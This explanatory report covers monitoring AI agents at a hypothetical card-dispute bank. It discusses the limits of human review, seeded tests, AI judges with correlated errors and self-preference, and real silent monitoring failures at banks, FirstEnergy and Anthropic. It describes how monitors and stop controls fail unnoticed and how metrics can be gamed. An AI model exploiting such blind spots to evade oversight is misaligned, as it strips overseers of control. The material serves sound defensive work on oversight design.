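If people often miss errors, a rule that requires human oversight may do too little good and also cause harm. Green (2021, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*) argues that people mostly can't do what oversight policies require, and that the policies legitimise flawed systems. On Green's account, a promise of human oversight creates a false sense of security about adopting an algorithm and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm that follows.

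This could easily happen at the card-dispute bank. Its board might approve the agent after reading that trained staff review the agent's decisions, though they review only 216 out of 10,000. If the board had read that nine harmful actions a day would still get through, it might have limited the agent to small disputes. When the gym customer complains, the bank can blame the analyst who upheld the refusal.

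Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that any human oversight would work. The justification would then need democratic public review and approval. The democratic step doesn't apply to a bank, but a bank could easily adopt the demand for evidence. Before launching the agent, it would measure what its analysts catch.

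Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share much of this diagnosis but draw a different conclusion. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses and overlook the new problems the combination creates. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do and to regulate the person and the machine as one system, drawing on experience with railways and nuclear reactors.

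Correcting errors is one of the nine roles they describe. Others include taking responsibility, protecting people's dignity and slowing a process. An analyst who catches few errors may still be worth employing to explain a refusal to an upset customer. This is a fair reply to Green's first objection, but it doesn't answer the second if the bank presents that analyst as a safeguard against errors.

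Another reply is to define what effective oversight requires. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Power, information and intentions roughly match the authority, ability and incentive in the FSB's test, which doesn't include self-control. If reviewers' attention wanders as much as the research on rare targets suggests, a bank can't secure self-control just by hiring capable people and paying them properly.

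Green's second objection is strongest when nobody has measured how well reviewers perform. A bank's board can decide whether human review is good enough if it knows that analysts stop about 11 of 20 harmful actions, but not if it knows only that a human is in the loop.

### Override rates and time per case

An override rate is the share of cases in which reviewers reverse the AI's decision. It costs almost nothing to collect, and a rate of 0% looks like the rubber-stamping that the FSB warns about. But a careful analyst can also have a day without overrides. At ten minutes per alert, she reads 48 alerts in eight hours. If 7.4% of them are real, she recognises 70% of those and she never reverses a sound decision, the chance that she reverses nothing all day is:

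(1 − 0.074 × 0.70)⁴⁸ ≈ 8%

A careful analyst would have no overrides on about one day in 13, and a whole week without them would be almost impossible. But if the vendor has fixed the agent's worst faults and only 0.5% of alerts are now real, the same analyst would have a 43% chance of a week without overrides. The bank learns how many alerts are real mainly from its analysts' decisions, so it can't tell from the override rate alone whether the agent has improved or the analyst has stopped reading the files.

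A plausible override rate can also mislead. If analysts reversed 16 alerts a day at random, their override rate would match the share of real alerts, but they would fix only about one harmful action and undo 15 sound decisions. Analysts can also meet a minimum rate by reversing $12 disputes that no merchant will contest.

Time per case is mainly useful for finding extremes. If an analyst closes an alert in 20 seconds and the evidence takes a minute to open, the analyst hasn't read it. Within the normal range, time is a weak guide. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. After adjusting for participants' other characteristics, the researchers found that those who took longer missed fewer errors but also "corrected" more figures that were right. Analysts can also easily inflate their times by leaving cases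 open.

### Second readings

In a second reading, another analyst judges the same case without seeing the first decision. If both analysts recognise 70% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, together they recognise 91%. The bank would stop between 14 and 15 harmful actions a day instead of 11, but would need another 36 hours of staff time. Laboratory results on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect are mixed, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

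Second readings also let a bank estimate how many harmful actions are in the queue, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two analysts read all 216 alerts and each find 11 harmful actions, 8 of which are on both lists. The second analyst found 8 of the first analyst's 11, or 73%. If she also found 73% of all the harmful actions, the queue contains about 15, which is close to the true number of 16. The bank could do this once a month rather than pay for two readings every day.

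The method fails if some errors are much harder to spot than others. Suppose ten of the 16 harmful actions are obvious, and each analyst finds only one in five of the other six. Each finds about 11, and about ten of those appear on both lists. The bank would estimate that the queue held 12 harmful actions and that each analyst was catching more than 90% of them. This is a realistic danger because catch rates varied so much by type of error in Beck and colleagues' experiment.

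Agreement between analysts is even easier to misread, because two analysts who approve everything agree 100% of the time. If the bank rewards agreement, analysts can confer before they answer or choose the decision they expect a colleague to make.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test puts a case with a known correct answer into the live flow. A bank employee might write a dispute in which the agent has wrongly refused a refund, place it in the alert queue, and record whether the analyst reverses the refusal. The software withdraws the case before any money moves. A case placed directly in the queue tests only the analysts, so the monitor needs a separate seeded test.

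Airports have for years tested their screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Screeners who spot a test image are told at once that it was a test. Becker and colleagues report that many countries require the system, and that screeners whose monthly performance drops below a set standard must take remedial training.

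Suppose the bank seeds 50 errors and its analysts catch 35, or 70%. A different 50 might have given a different result, so the bank needs a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, calculates it from the observed rate p and the number of seeds n:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.70 and n = 50, the true rate is probably between 56% and 81%. If it were really 56%, the analysts would have been unusually lucky to catch 35, and if it were 81%, unusually unlucky. More seeds narrow the range:

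| Seeded errors caught | Likely true catch rate | Harmful actions stopped, of 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | 6 to 14 |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% | 9 to 13 |
| 140 of 200 | 63% to 76% | 10 to 12 |

Analysts take just over eight hours to read fifty seeds, which is not much time to spend measuring the whole team. But if five analysts share them, each reads only ten, too few for the bank to rank individuals fairly.

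The range allows only for chance. If the seeds are easier to catch than real errors, the true rate could be well below 56%. The manager responsible for the score has a reason to choose easy seeds, so somebody else should write them, preferably from errors found through complaints. Analysts may also learn to recognise seeds, perhaps because the invented customers have no account history, or warn each other when one appears. They would then review the seeds carefully and rush the rest.

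Seeds might also make people better at finding real errors, though the evidence is less convincing. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters among similar ones, and scattered "probe" trials that always contained a target through the task. In one experiment with 32 students, the share of targets they found outside the probes rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. A similar gain at the bank would stop about one more harmful action a day. In another experiment, with 160 students and two different targets, detection did not improve for a target that never appeared in the probes. A bank that seeded only unopened emails might therefore make its analysts better at spotting unopened emails but not misread dates.

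*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

### Changes to workload, display and incentives

Many obvious remedies for missing rare targets have failed in the laboratory. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including pairing searchers and forcing slower responses, and only one raised detection. That remedy, short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues list other failures, such as using an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at.

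These results suggest that requiring ten minutes per alert would achieve little by itself. Time may still matter, because an analyst with only about four minutes may be unable to read the evidence at all. Green similarly described people who review automated decisions on email accounts as "on a tight schedule" with many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

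Extra work can discourage people from correcting a machine. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's figure. Those participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also made fewer unnecessary corrections. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% rather than 66%, though the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. A twenty-minute form for every reversal would be a much larger burden than typing one number. A bank could ask for a one-line reason whether the analyst upholds or reverses the agent, so that neither choice is easier.

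The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. This may not be enough, because the analysts in Bono's trial knew the agent's approximate accuracy and still missed 46% of the falsely cleared emails. Bono estimated that about four-fifths of the productivity gain came from narrowing the queue, and the rest from showing analysts the agent's verdicts and explanations. The card-dispute bank might therefore keep most of the benefit of its monitor by using it to choose which disputes analysts read, and hiding the agent's decision until the analysts have recorded their own. This is an inference from the trial, which did not report whether hiding the verdicts helped analysts catch the planted errors.

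Paying for accuracy has a weak record. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it had no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying their best. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets compared with equal ones, although rarity still mattered more than the reward. This is a reason for the bank to give a caught error more weight than a dismissed false alarm, provided it also penalises wrongful reversals.

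The choice of reviewer may matter more than the bonus. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it, though they also rejected more correct figures. Only about 1,200 participants answered the questions about their attitudes, and nobody has shown that making an enthusiast more sceptical would have the same effect.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people did better when researchers gave them false feedback, which in earlier work meant telling people they had missed targets that weren't there. A bank shouldn't lie to its staff, but it can honestly make errors seem more common by seeding them. Becker and colleagues think this effect is why their probes worked, and that the feedback itself was less important. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case is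 associated with greater reluctance to report rare targets, so the bank would do better to show analysts the seeded errors they missed than to send them 200 messages a day confirming that alerts were false alarms.

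## Can one AI system watch another?

Yes, and banks will probably come to depend on it, because an AI monitor can read far more of an agent's work than staff can. A monitor adds much less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent or another monitor. Language models often share mistakes, so a bank should measure the overlap before counting two monitors as two safeguards.

### Why firms want AI monitors

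The card-dispute agent settles about 10,000 disputes a day. The bank's classifier narrows these to 216 alerts, but it recognises only the kinds of mistake in the labelled cases it was trained on. A language model can read the gym customer's emails and compare them with the refund rules. If it takes 20 seconds per dispute, one copy would need about 56 hours to get through a day's disputes, and three copies running in parallel would need under 19. The same reading would take more than 200 staff.

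Financial firms raised the problem of scale with the Bank of England in late 2025, at three roundtables for large global banks, UK-focused banks and insurers. Several participants did not think traditional validation could continue in its current form as generative and agentic AI spread (Bank of England, 2026). Validators have usually tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is much harder for complex AI. Participants also thought agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk managers to put more effort into testing, monitoring and limiting what whole AI systems do.

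These were the participants' views, not the Bank's policy. The Bank did not identify the speakers, so readers can't tell which firms had tried to validate an agent and failed. The firms also had an interest in the answer, since cautious risk functions may delay their AI projects. But most participants did not want detailed new AI rules, and several praised the UK's existing model risk statement as pragmatic. Participants complained mainly about how firms carry out validation.

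The complaint has a sound technical basis. A language model's answers vary, and there is often no single correct answer to test them against, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members of the consortium, an industry discussion group, also expected human-in-the-loop review to come under strain as firms adopt agents.

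### What the FSB and IOSCO say

The FSB's June draft discusses "AI-in-the-loop" oversight, in which AI alerts help people monitor AI. It also accepts that monitoring agents may sometimes need to be continuous or "performed by AI", and suggests that firms explore automating some performance tests as they put AI to more uses.

The Asian Banker summed up the draft with the headline *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The headline is slightly stronger than the draft, which keeps people in control and presents AI monitoring as one of several options. The final version calls for closer human oversight of higher-risk uses. A bank can meet that call and still use AI monitoring by having a language model read every dispute and a person approve the largest refunds.

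IOSCO's toolkit for securities supervisors applies to every type of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). If a broker used a language model to judge its trading agent, a supervisor could therefore ask about both systems. The toolkit's areas of focus include outside vendors and recordkeeping. Applying these general headings to the judge, a supervisor could ask whether the same company supplies both systems and whether the broker keeps the judge's verdicts.

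### How a language-model monitor works

Using a language model as a monitor is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. The paper describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. At the card-dispute bank, such a monitor would handle the gym refusal in five steps.

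First, the monitor needs instructions. Bank staff write down what counts as a harmful decision, which refund rules apply and what each score means, perhaps with a few worked examples. The FSB warns that small changes to a prompt can significantly change a language model's output. If someone rewrites "flag refusals that ignore evidence" as "flag unreasonable refusals", the bank has a different monitor and should test it again.

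Next, the bank's software gives the monitor a record of the case. If the record contains only the agent's summary, the monitor can't find the cancellation email. If it contains the customer's documents and a list of the ones the agent opened, the monitor can find the email and see that the agent didn't open it. The agent's written reasoning may also help, although a monitor that reads a persuasive explanation first could be more likely to accept it. The bank can check this by running the monitor on the same cases with and without the reasoning.

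The monitor then produces a score, usually with a short explanation. A score of 0.83 from a language model may not mean an 83% chance of harm. To check, the bank has to collect many cases that scored around 0.83 and count how many were harmful. If only half were, the bank can still use the score to rank cases, but not as a probability.

Software compares the score with the 0.70 threshold, and a higher score triggers the last step, escalation. A large refund could wait for an analyst's approval, while the gym refusal could go into the ordinary alert queue.

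Repeated runs can give different results. Suppose the gym refusal scores 0.83, 0.74, 0.66, 0.79 and 0.71 on five attempts. Four would reach an analyst and one would not. If each run has an 80% chance of flagging the case, running the monitor three times and taking the majority verdict raises the chance to:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

This triples the processing cost. It also doesn't help with a mistake the monitor makes every time, such as getting the gym's notice period wrong.

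Many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor frontier models, the most capable AI systems, are weakening. This gives a bank another reason to retest the monitor when it moves its agent to a newer model.

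### How reliable are language-model judges?

Much of the research concerns AI judges that compare or grade AI answers, a task similar to scoring an agent's actions. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2025), dietitians and clinical psychologists chose between pairs of AI answers in their own fields. Language-model judges agreed with the experts' overall preference 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

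Those figures would be worrying for a monitor, but they don't predict how well one would handle card disputes. A question about a refund deadline usually has a right answer, unlike the choice between two diet plans, on which experts may reasonably disagree. The judges in the experiment were also much weaker than the models a bank could use in December 2026.

Because harmful actions are so rare, agreement with experts is a poor measure of a judge, just as accuracy is a poor measure of an analyst. A judge that approved everything would agree with a perfect expert on 99.8% of the day's disputes. The bank needs to measure separately the share of harmful actions that the judge flags and the share of harmless ones that it flags.

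Language models have also been inconsistent graders. When Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had them grade the same material repeatedly, their scores varied considerably from run to run. The FSB treats such inconsistency as a general reliability problem, since an AI system may be capable of a task without performing it consistently.

Some AI judges also favour answers from related models. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' scores with human ratings to separate this bias from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, overrated their own answers and those of other models in the same family.

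At the dispute bank, a judge that favoured the agent would score its decisions as less harmful than they are. If a judge from the same family as the agent gave the gym refusal 0.65 where an unrelated judge would give 0.83, the case would fall below the threshold and nobody would read it. A bank could easily choose two systems from the same family by accident, because one contract for both is cheaper and simpler.

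Using a monitoring model from a different vendor may not make it independent enough of the model it watches. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models were by how much their mistakes overlapped. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. The overlap was also greater among more capable models.

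Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covered more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the older agreement and consistency figures are probably too pessimistic. There is less reason to expect shared errors to have faded, because in both studies the better models shared more of them.

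### The judge and the agent can make the same mistake

A judge only helps with the decisions that the agent got wrong, and those may be the ones the judge is also likely to get wrong. Suppose a judge misreads the dates in 10% of ordinary disputes. If it runs on the same underlying model as the agent, it might misread 60% of the files that the agent misread, because both have trouble with the same odd date formats. A test on ordinary disputes would show 90% accuracy, but the judge would catch only 40% of the agent's date errors.

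So the test cases should include the agent's own mistakes, gathered from complaints, corrected alerts and earlier investigations. Testing only on typical disputes, however many, would make the judge look more reliable than it is.

### Do two monitors catch more than one?

The bank might keep its classifier and add a language-model judge, so that a dispute reaches an analyst if either monitor flags it. Suppose each monitor misses 20% of harmful actions. The share that both miss is:

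20% × the share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses

If the errors are independent, the second monitor misses 20% of whatever the first one missed, just as it misses 20% of everything else. The pair then misses 20% × 20% = 4%. If the two monitors miss exactly the same cases, the pair misses 20%, and the bank has paid for a second monitor that catches nothing new. The bank has about 600 harmful actions in 30 days, so the difference is large:

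| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Missed by both | Harmful actions missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 4% | 24 |
| 50% | 10% | 60 |
| 75% | 15% | 90 |
| 100% (identical misses) | 20% | 120 |

A bank shouldn't assume the result will be 4% or better. Some disputes are hard, with blurred receipts or contradictory emails, and any two monitors will tend to miss those. The result could be better than 4% if each monitor were strong where the other was weak.

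A second monitor also adds work. If each one flags 2% of harmless actions and these false alarms are independent, the pair produces about 395 false alarms a day instead of 200. Analysts would need 69 hours to read the queue rather than 36. The bank could send a case to an analyst only when both monitors flag it, which would cut the false alarms to about four a day. But if their misses are also independent, the pair would then catch about 13 of 20 harmful actions (64%), compared with 16 for one monitor.

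The bank can measure how much the two monitors' misses overlap if it has enough cases with known answers. Suppose it runs 200 harmful actions through both monitors. Each misses 40, including 22 that both miss. If their errors were independent, both would miss only about eight. The pair therefore misses 11% of these cases, which is much better than the 20% that each monitor misses alone but well above the 4% expected with independent errors.

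To reduce the overlap, the bank should choose monitors that work differently. Similarly, the FSB says that benchmarking, in which a firm compares one AI system's output with another's, is most helpful when the second system takes a different perspective, such as by using other data or another method. For example, a fixed rule that flags every refusal where the agent left a document unopened is crude, but it doesn't read emails, so it can't misread them. Adding this rule to a language-model judge might help more than adding a second language model that costs a hundred times as much.

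### What remains for people

People still have to choose the threshold, and the FSB generally prefers firms to set performance limits before they see the outputs. A manager who sees the results first may be tempted to choose a limit the judge already meets. People also need to review the threshold whenever the vendor updates the judge's model, since a case that used to score 0.75 might now score 0.60.

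They also have to test the judge against cases that experts have labelled. Where there is no obvious right answer, the FSB suggests using subject-matter experts from several disciplines. The dispute bank might use a card-dispute specialist, a compliance officer and a complaints handler, each labelling the cases before seeing the judge's verdict. If they disagree about a case, the instructions to the judge are probably unclear on that point. US model risk guidance does not cover a language-model judge, so the bank has to schedule this work itself.

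Finding enough harmful cases takes the most time. Each day, the existing classifier leaves 9,784 disputes unflagged, including four with harmful actions. An analyst reading those disputes at random would need about 408 hours to find one. A language-model judge could make the search practical. Suppose it read all the unflagged disputes, picked out two of the four harmful ones, and wrongly picked 1% of the rest. Analysts would then have about 100 cases to read and would find one harmful action for every eight hours of work.

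This may be the best early use for an AI judge, because the bank learns about its classifier's blind spots without relying on the judge to stop anything. The sample of cases would still be biased, because it would leave out whatever both systems missed.

Cases where the two monitors disagree also need human review. If the classifier scores a refusal at 0.30 and the judge scores it at 0.90, an average of 0.60 would put it below the threshold and hide the disagreement. An analyst should read the file and decide, preferably before seeing either score. The analyst may find that the bank's policy is ambiguous, for instance on whether a cancellation email sent at 11 p.m. on the last day counts. Someone with authority over refund policy then has to settle it, or the agent and both monitors will keep applying different rules.

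Finally, a person has to answer for the outcome. If the agent refuses the gym refund and the judge scores the refusal at 0.10, the head of card disputes still has to explain the decision to the customer and put it right. Saying that the judge approved the refusal would be no better an explanation than saying that the agent decided it. The manager should be able to say when the bank last tested the judge, what share of harmful actions it caught, and why the bank considered that good enough to let the agent settle disputes without a person reading them.

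## How do monitoring systems fail without anyone noticing?

A monitor can fail unnoticed because staff see only the alerts it produces, so when there is no alert, they can't tell whether nothing was wrong or the monitor missed something. The best-documented cases come from two UK banks, a US bank and an Ohio electricity company. The banks' systems watched customers and traders, and the electricity company's watched power lines. None of these cases involved a modern AI monitor, but the parts that broke were data feeds, settings and alarm software, which AI monitors also depend on. In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed a similar gap.

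### Eight kinds of fault

At the card-dispute bank, each action passes from the log to the monitor, and may then go to the alert queue and an analyst. A fault can go unnoticed at any of these points, or in the stop control.

| Fault | Example at the card-dispute bank | What staff would see |
|---|---|---|
| Activity never sent to the monitor | Engineers forget to connect 3,000 mobile-app disputes a day to the log | A shorter queue |
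| Broken or partial data feed | The monitor rejects 400 records a day because the merchant code is blank | A slightly shorter queue |
| Stopped process | The scoring software freezes at 2 a.m., but its server keeps running | An empty queue and a green light |
| Wrong threshold or list | An engineer raises the threshold to 0.90 for a test and forgets to change it back | A shorter queue |
| Drift in the data | Merchants start sending photographs of receipts, which the classifier never saw in training, and it scores harmful actions too low | A queue of nearly the usual length |
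| Undelivered alert | Alerts about business cards go to the inbox of an analyst who left in March | A shorter queue for everyone else |
| Stale display | The dashboard freezes on Tuesday's figures | Normal figures all week |
| Stop control that does not act | The duty manager stops the agent, but a second copy keeps settling mobile-app disputes | A message that the agent has stopped |

Faults can also combine. If the scoring software and the dashboard freeze together, the manager sees a normal day's figures and the analysts assume the alerts are late.

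Small faults are especially hard to see in the queue. The bank averages 216 alerts a day, and if alerts are independent, that number ordinarily varies by about 15 (the square root of 216) even when nothing is wrong. Rejecting 400 of the 10,000 records removes only about nine alerts. The mobile-app fault removes about 65, which somebody should notice, though they may not realise what it means.

### Missing data at JPMorgan and Metro Bank

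Banks that trade on exchanges use surveillance software to look for market manipulation, such as spoofing (placing orders and then cancelling them to mislead other traders). J.P. Morgan Securities set up some of its data feeds wrongly, so many orders never reached this software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, described the fault in *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024). From 2014 to 2021, the firm failed to monitor billions of order messages on one US exchange, more than 99% of the total. Most came from three algorithmic trading firms that traded through the bank. Gaps of varying sizes affected at least 30 trading venues.

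The firm checked for missing data every quarter, but it left out feeds that came directly from exchanges. It mistakenly assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing, when even accurate records can fail to reach the firm.

JPMorgan found the gaps itself in June 2021, while connecting a new exchange. Nine months earlier, as part of a settlement over charges of spoofing and poor supervision, it had told the CFTC that its systems now monitored trades on more than 40 exchanges. The firm has said it did not know about the gaps at the time. The CFTC does not describe any ignored warnings from staff, so the clearest missed opportunity was the quarterly check.

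US regulators fined the bank a total of about $448 million, after a credit. The OCC (2024) fined it $250 million. The Federal Reserve added $98.2 million, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade*. The CFTC fined it $200 million but credited half of that against the other fines. The OCC (2024) called the gaps "unsafe or unsound banking practices". US agencies can still use that standard under the 2026 model risk guidance, although the OCC reached its finding before they began redefining the term. When it announced its penalty, the CFTC (2024) told other firms to make sure, through testing and other means, that complete data reach their surveillance systems.

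A JPMorgan spokesperson said the bank's review of the missed data had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients (InvestmentNews, *JPMorgan fined $348M for falling short on trading surveillance*). Two months later, the CFTC still required the firm to complete a review and report any misconduct. The OCC ended its order in March 2026 without explaining why (Bloomberg Law, *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps*, 2026).

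Metro Bank's fault was smaller as a share of its business, but how people missed it is much better documented. In June 2016 the UK bank introduced software that checked transactions for signs of money laundering. The software rejected any transaction if it had no record of the account. When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the bank's database put a later date on the account record than the data feed was set to collect. The feed left the record out, and the software rejected every transaction on that account until somebody updated the record.

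According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *Final Notice* (2024) to Metro Bank, the dating error lasted three years and affected about 166,000 accounts. Together with other data problems, it left more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion unmonitored. These were about 6% of the bank's transactions by number, but 7.6% by value. The average unmonitored transaction was about £847, compared with about £659 for the rest.

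A firm should not assume that activity missing from its monitoring is typical of its business. A money launderer, for example, might well start moving money on the day an account opens. At the card-dispute bank, if half of the day's 20 harmful actions were in the 3,000 mobile-app disputes, about 12 of the 20 would go undetected during the fault, compared with about nine if harmful actions were spread evenly.

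Metro Bank's software put rejected records in folders, with files explaining why it had rejected them, but nobody regularly reviewed the account and transaction records there. The folders also received thousands of the bank's own internal transactions each day, which did not need monitoring, so staff who opened the folders could not easily tell how many customer transactions were missing from monitoring.

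Some staff realised this was serious. The IT team had foreseen the problem of rejected records before the software went live. In January 2018, a committee that included senior staff agreed to review it, but removed the decision from the final minutes because the concern "had not yet been substantiated". The review was how the bank would have substantiated the concern. In April, an internal report warned that if a record failed to extract, "it may fail silently". By July, a risk committee had ranked rejected records among its top five risks. A month later, the committee left the matter with a junior colleague who was moving to another team, and stopped tracking it.

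Metro Bank found the dating error in April 2019 while testing an upgrade to a different system, and corrected it that July. The software rejected about 1.35 million transaction records in July but only 438 in August. The bank did not introduce a daily count of records sent and received until December 2020, so for 17 months it had no ongoing way to confirm that the correction was working. It could not later identify who had been responsible before 2020 for checking that the data were complete.

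The FCA fined Metro Bank £16.7 million. When the bank eventually reviewed the missed transactions, it sent the authorities 153 more suspicious activity reports. *Metro Bank*, a commentary by the law firm Hickman & Rose, notes that the FCA had also criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander within three years, and that faulty data feeds seemed to be a recurring problem.

### Starling Bank's short list

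At Starling, an app-based UK bank, the software received customers' names but checked them against only a small part of the UK government's list of people under financial sanctions. Banks must not provide certain services to people on that list. From July 2017 to January 2023, a wrong setting limited the check on individual customers to listed people with UK citizenship or residence. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling, that was 39 of the 3,088 people on the list.

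The effect of the fault grew as the bank went from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to about 3.6 million in 2023. Staff in the second line of defence found the fault in January 2023, when they reviewed the whole screening process and saw that the software had produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022.

Starling went seven months without a sanctions alert, which should have stood out at a bank with millions of customers. But the bank had no regular reports on the number of alerts, so managers had no figure to question. It also had no formal method for testing the software, either at launch or afterwards.

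The FCA, Starling's regulator, had described the central problem almost two years earlier. In March 2021, it wrote that Starling was screening customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it, which contradicted the bank's own policy. In February 2022, after changes to the sanctions on Russia, the FCA reminded thousands of firms to use the latest complete list. Although the system produced no alert about the fault, Starling had reason to know about it.

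Starling corrected the setting in February 2023 and checked its 3.5 million active customers again, which produced about 48,000 alerts. An alert is only a possible match, and many people share a name with somebody on a sanctions list, so the total is a poor measure of how many sanctioned people had accounts. The bank did identify at least one sanctioned person who had opened an account.

The FCA fined Starling £29 million both for the screening fault and for opening more than 54,000 accounts for higher-risk customers after agreeing not to. Starling accepted the findings and apologised (Starling Bank, 2024).

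### The alarm that stopped in 2003

On 14 August 2003, the control room at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, lost the alarms that alerted operators to changes on the grid. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, nobody in the control room understood for over an hour that the alarm system was not working properly.

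The alarm software had apparently stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 the main server failed and automatically moved its programs, including the stalled alarm software, to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both servers paged the IT staff, who restarted the main one by 15:08. Their diagnostic checks showed that every expected program was running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The IT staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving, and learned about the failure only at 15:42, when an operator told them.

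FirstEnergy's system was still collecting valid data about the grid, so careful operators could have monitored it themselves if they had known that the alarms were down. They had several clues. Some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three, and paper charts showed flat lines because they kept repeating the last reading. Another electricity company called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly failed. The operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the call. The alarm software had failed before, but the company had no alarm to warn operators if it failed again.

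Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major power lines failed after touching overgrown trees. The operators did not realise how much trouble the grid was in, and soon after 16:00 the failures began to spread. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force attributed it to four groups of causes, including poor tree trimming and inadequate awareness of conditions on the grid, so the alarm failure was only part of the explanation.

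The regional grid coordinator, which should have been able to warn FirstEnergy, had a separate fault that afternoon that also went unnoticed at first. One of its analysts switched off the automatic schedule for a tool that modelled the state of the grid while he corrected a data problem, then forgot to switch it back on and went to lunch. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but further data problems kept the tool from working fully until 16:04.

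The investigators made 46 recommendations, led by a call to replace voluntary reliability rules with mandatory ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. NERC, the North American electricity reliability body, also told FirstEnergy to correct the alarm software and write a procedure for telling operators when they had lost a critical function (*August 14, 2003, Blackout*).

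### Disclosed gaps in AI monitoring

Anthropic develops the Claude models and uses automated classifiers to stop them from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on conversations from the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received nothing from these platforms.

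This is the same kind of fault as the missing mobile-app disputes. Even excellent classifiers would not have helped, because they never received the conversations.

Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result is reassuring, but it depends heavily on the model's judgement, because a harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 failed to flag would not have been among the 62.

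Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. It still raised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its February report had not considered the feedback platforms at all. It also saw an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That is a sensible response to finding a fault that had gone unnoticed. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic's disclosures are poor evidence that its monitoring is worse than anyone else's.

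Anthropic has also disclosed limits to how it monitors AI agents. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), about half of the text that agents process reaches a monitor that reads both the instructions and the response. A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to researchers. The public version of the report leaves out specific weaknesses for security reasons. The partial coverage is less dangerous than an unnoticed fault of the same size, because Anthropic can allow for it when deciding what its agents may do. But the weekly number of cases would ordinarily vary by about seven, so a new fault that removed a tenth of them would be almost impossible to detect from that number.

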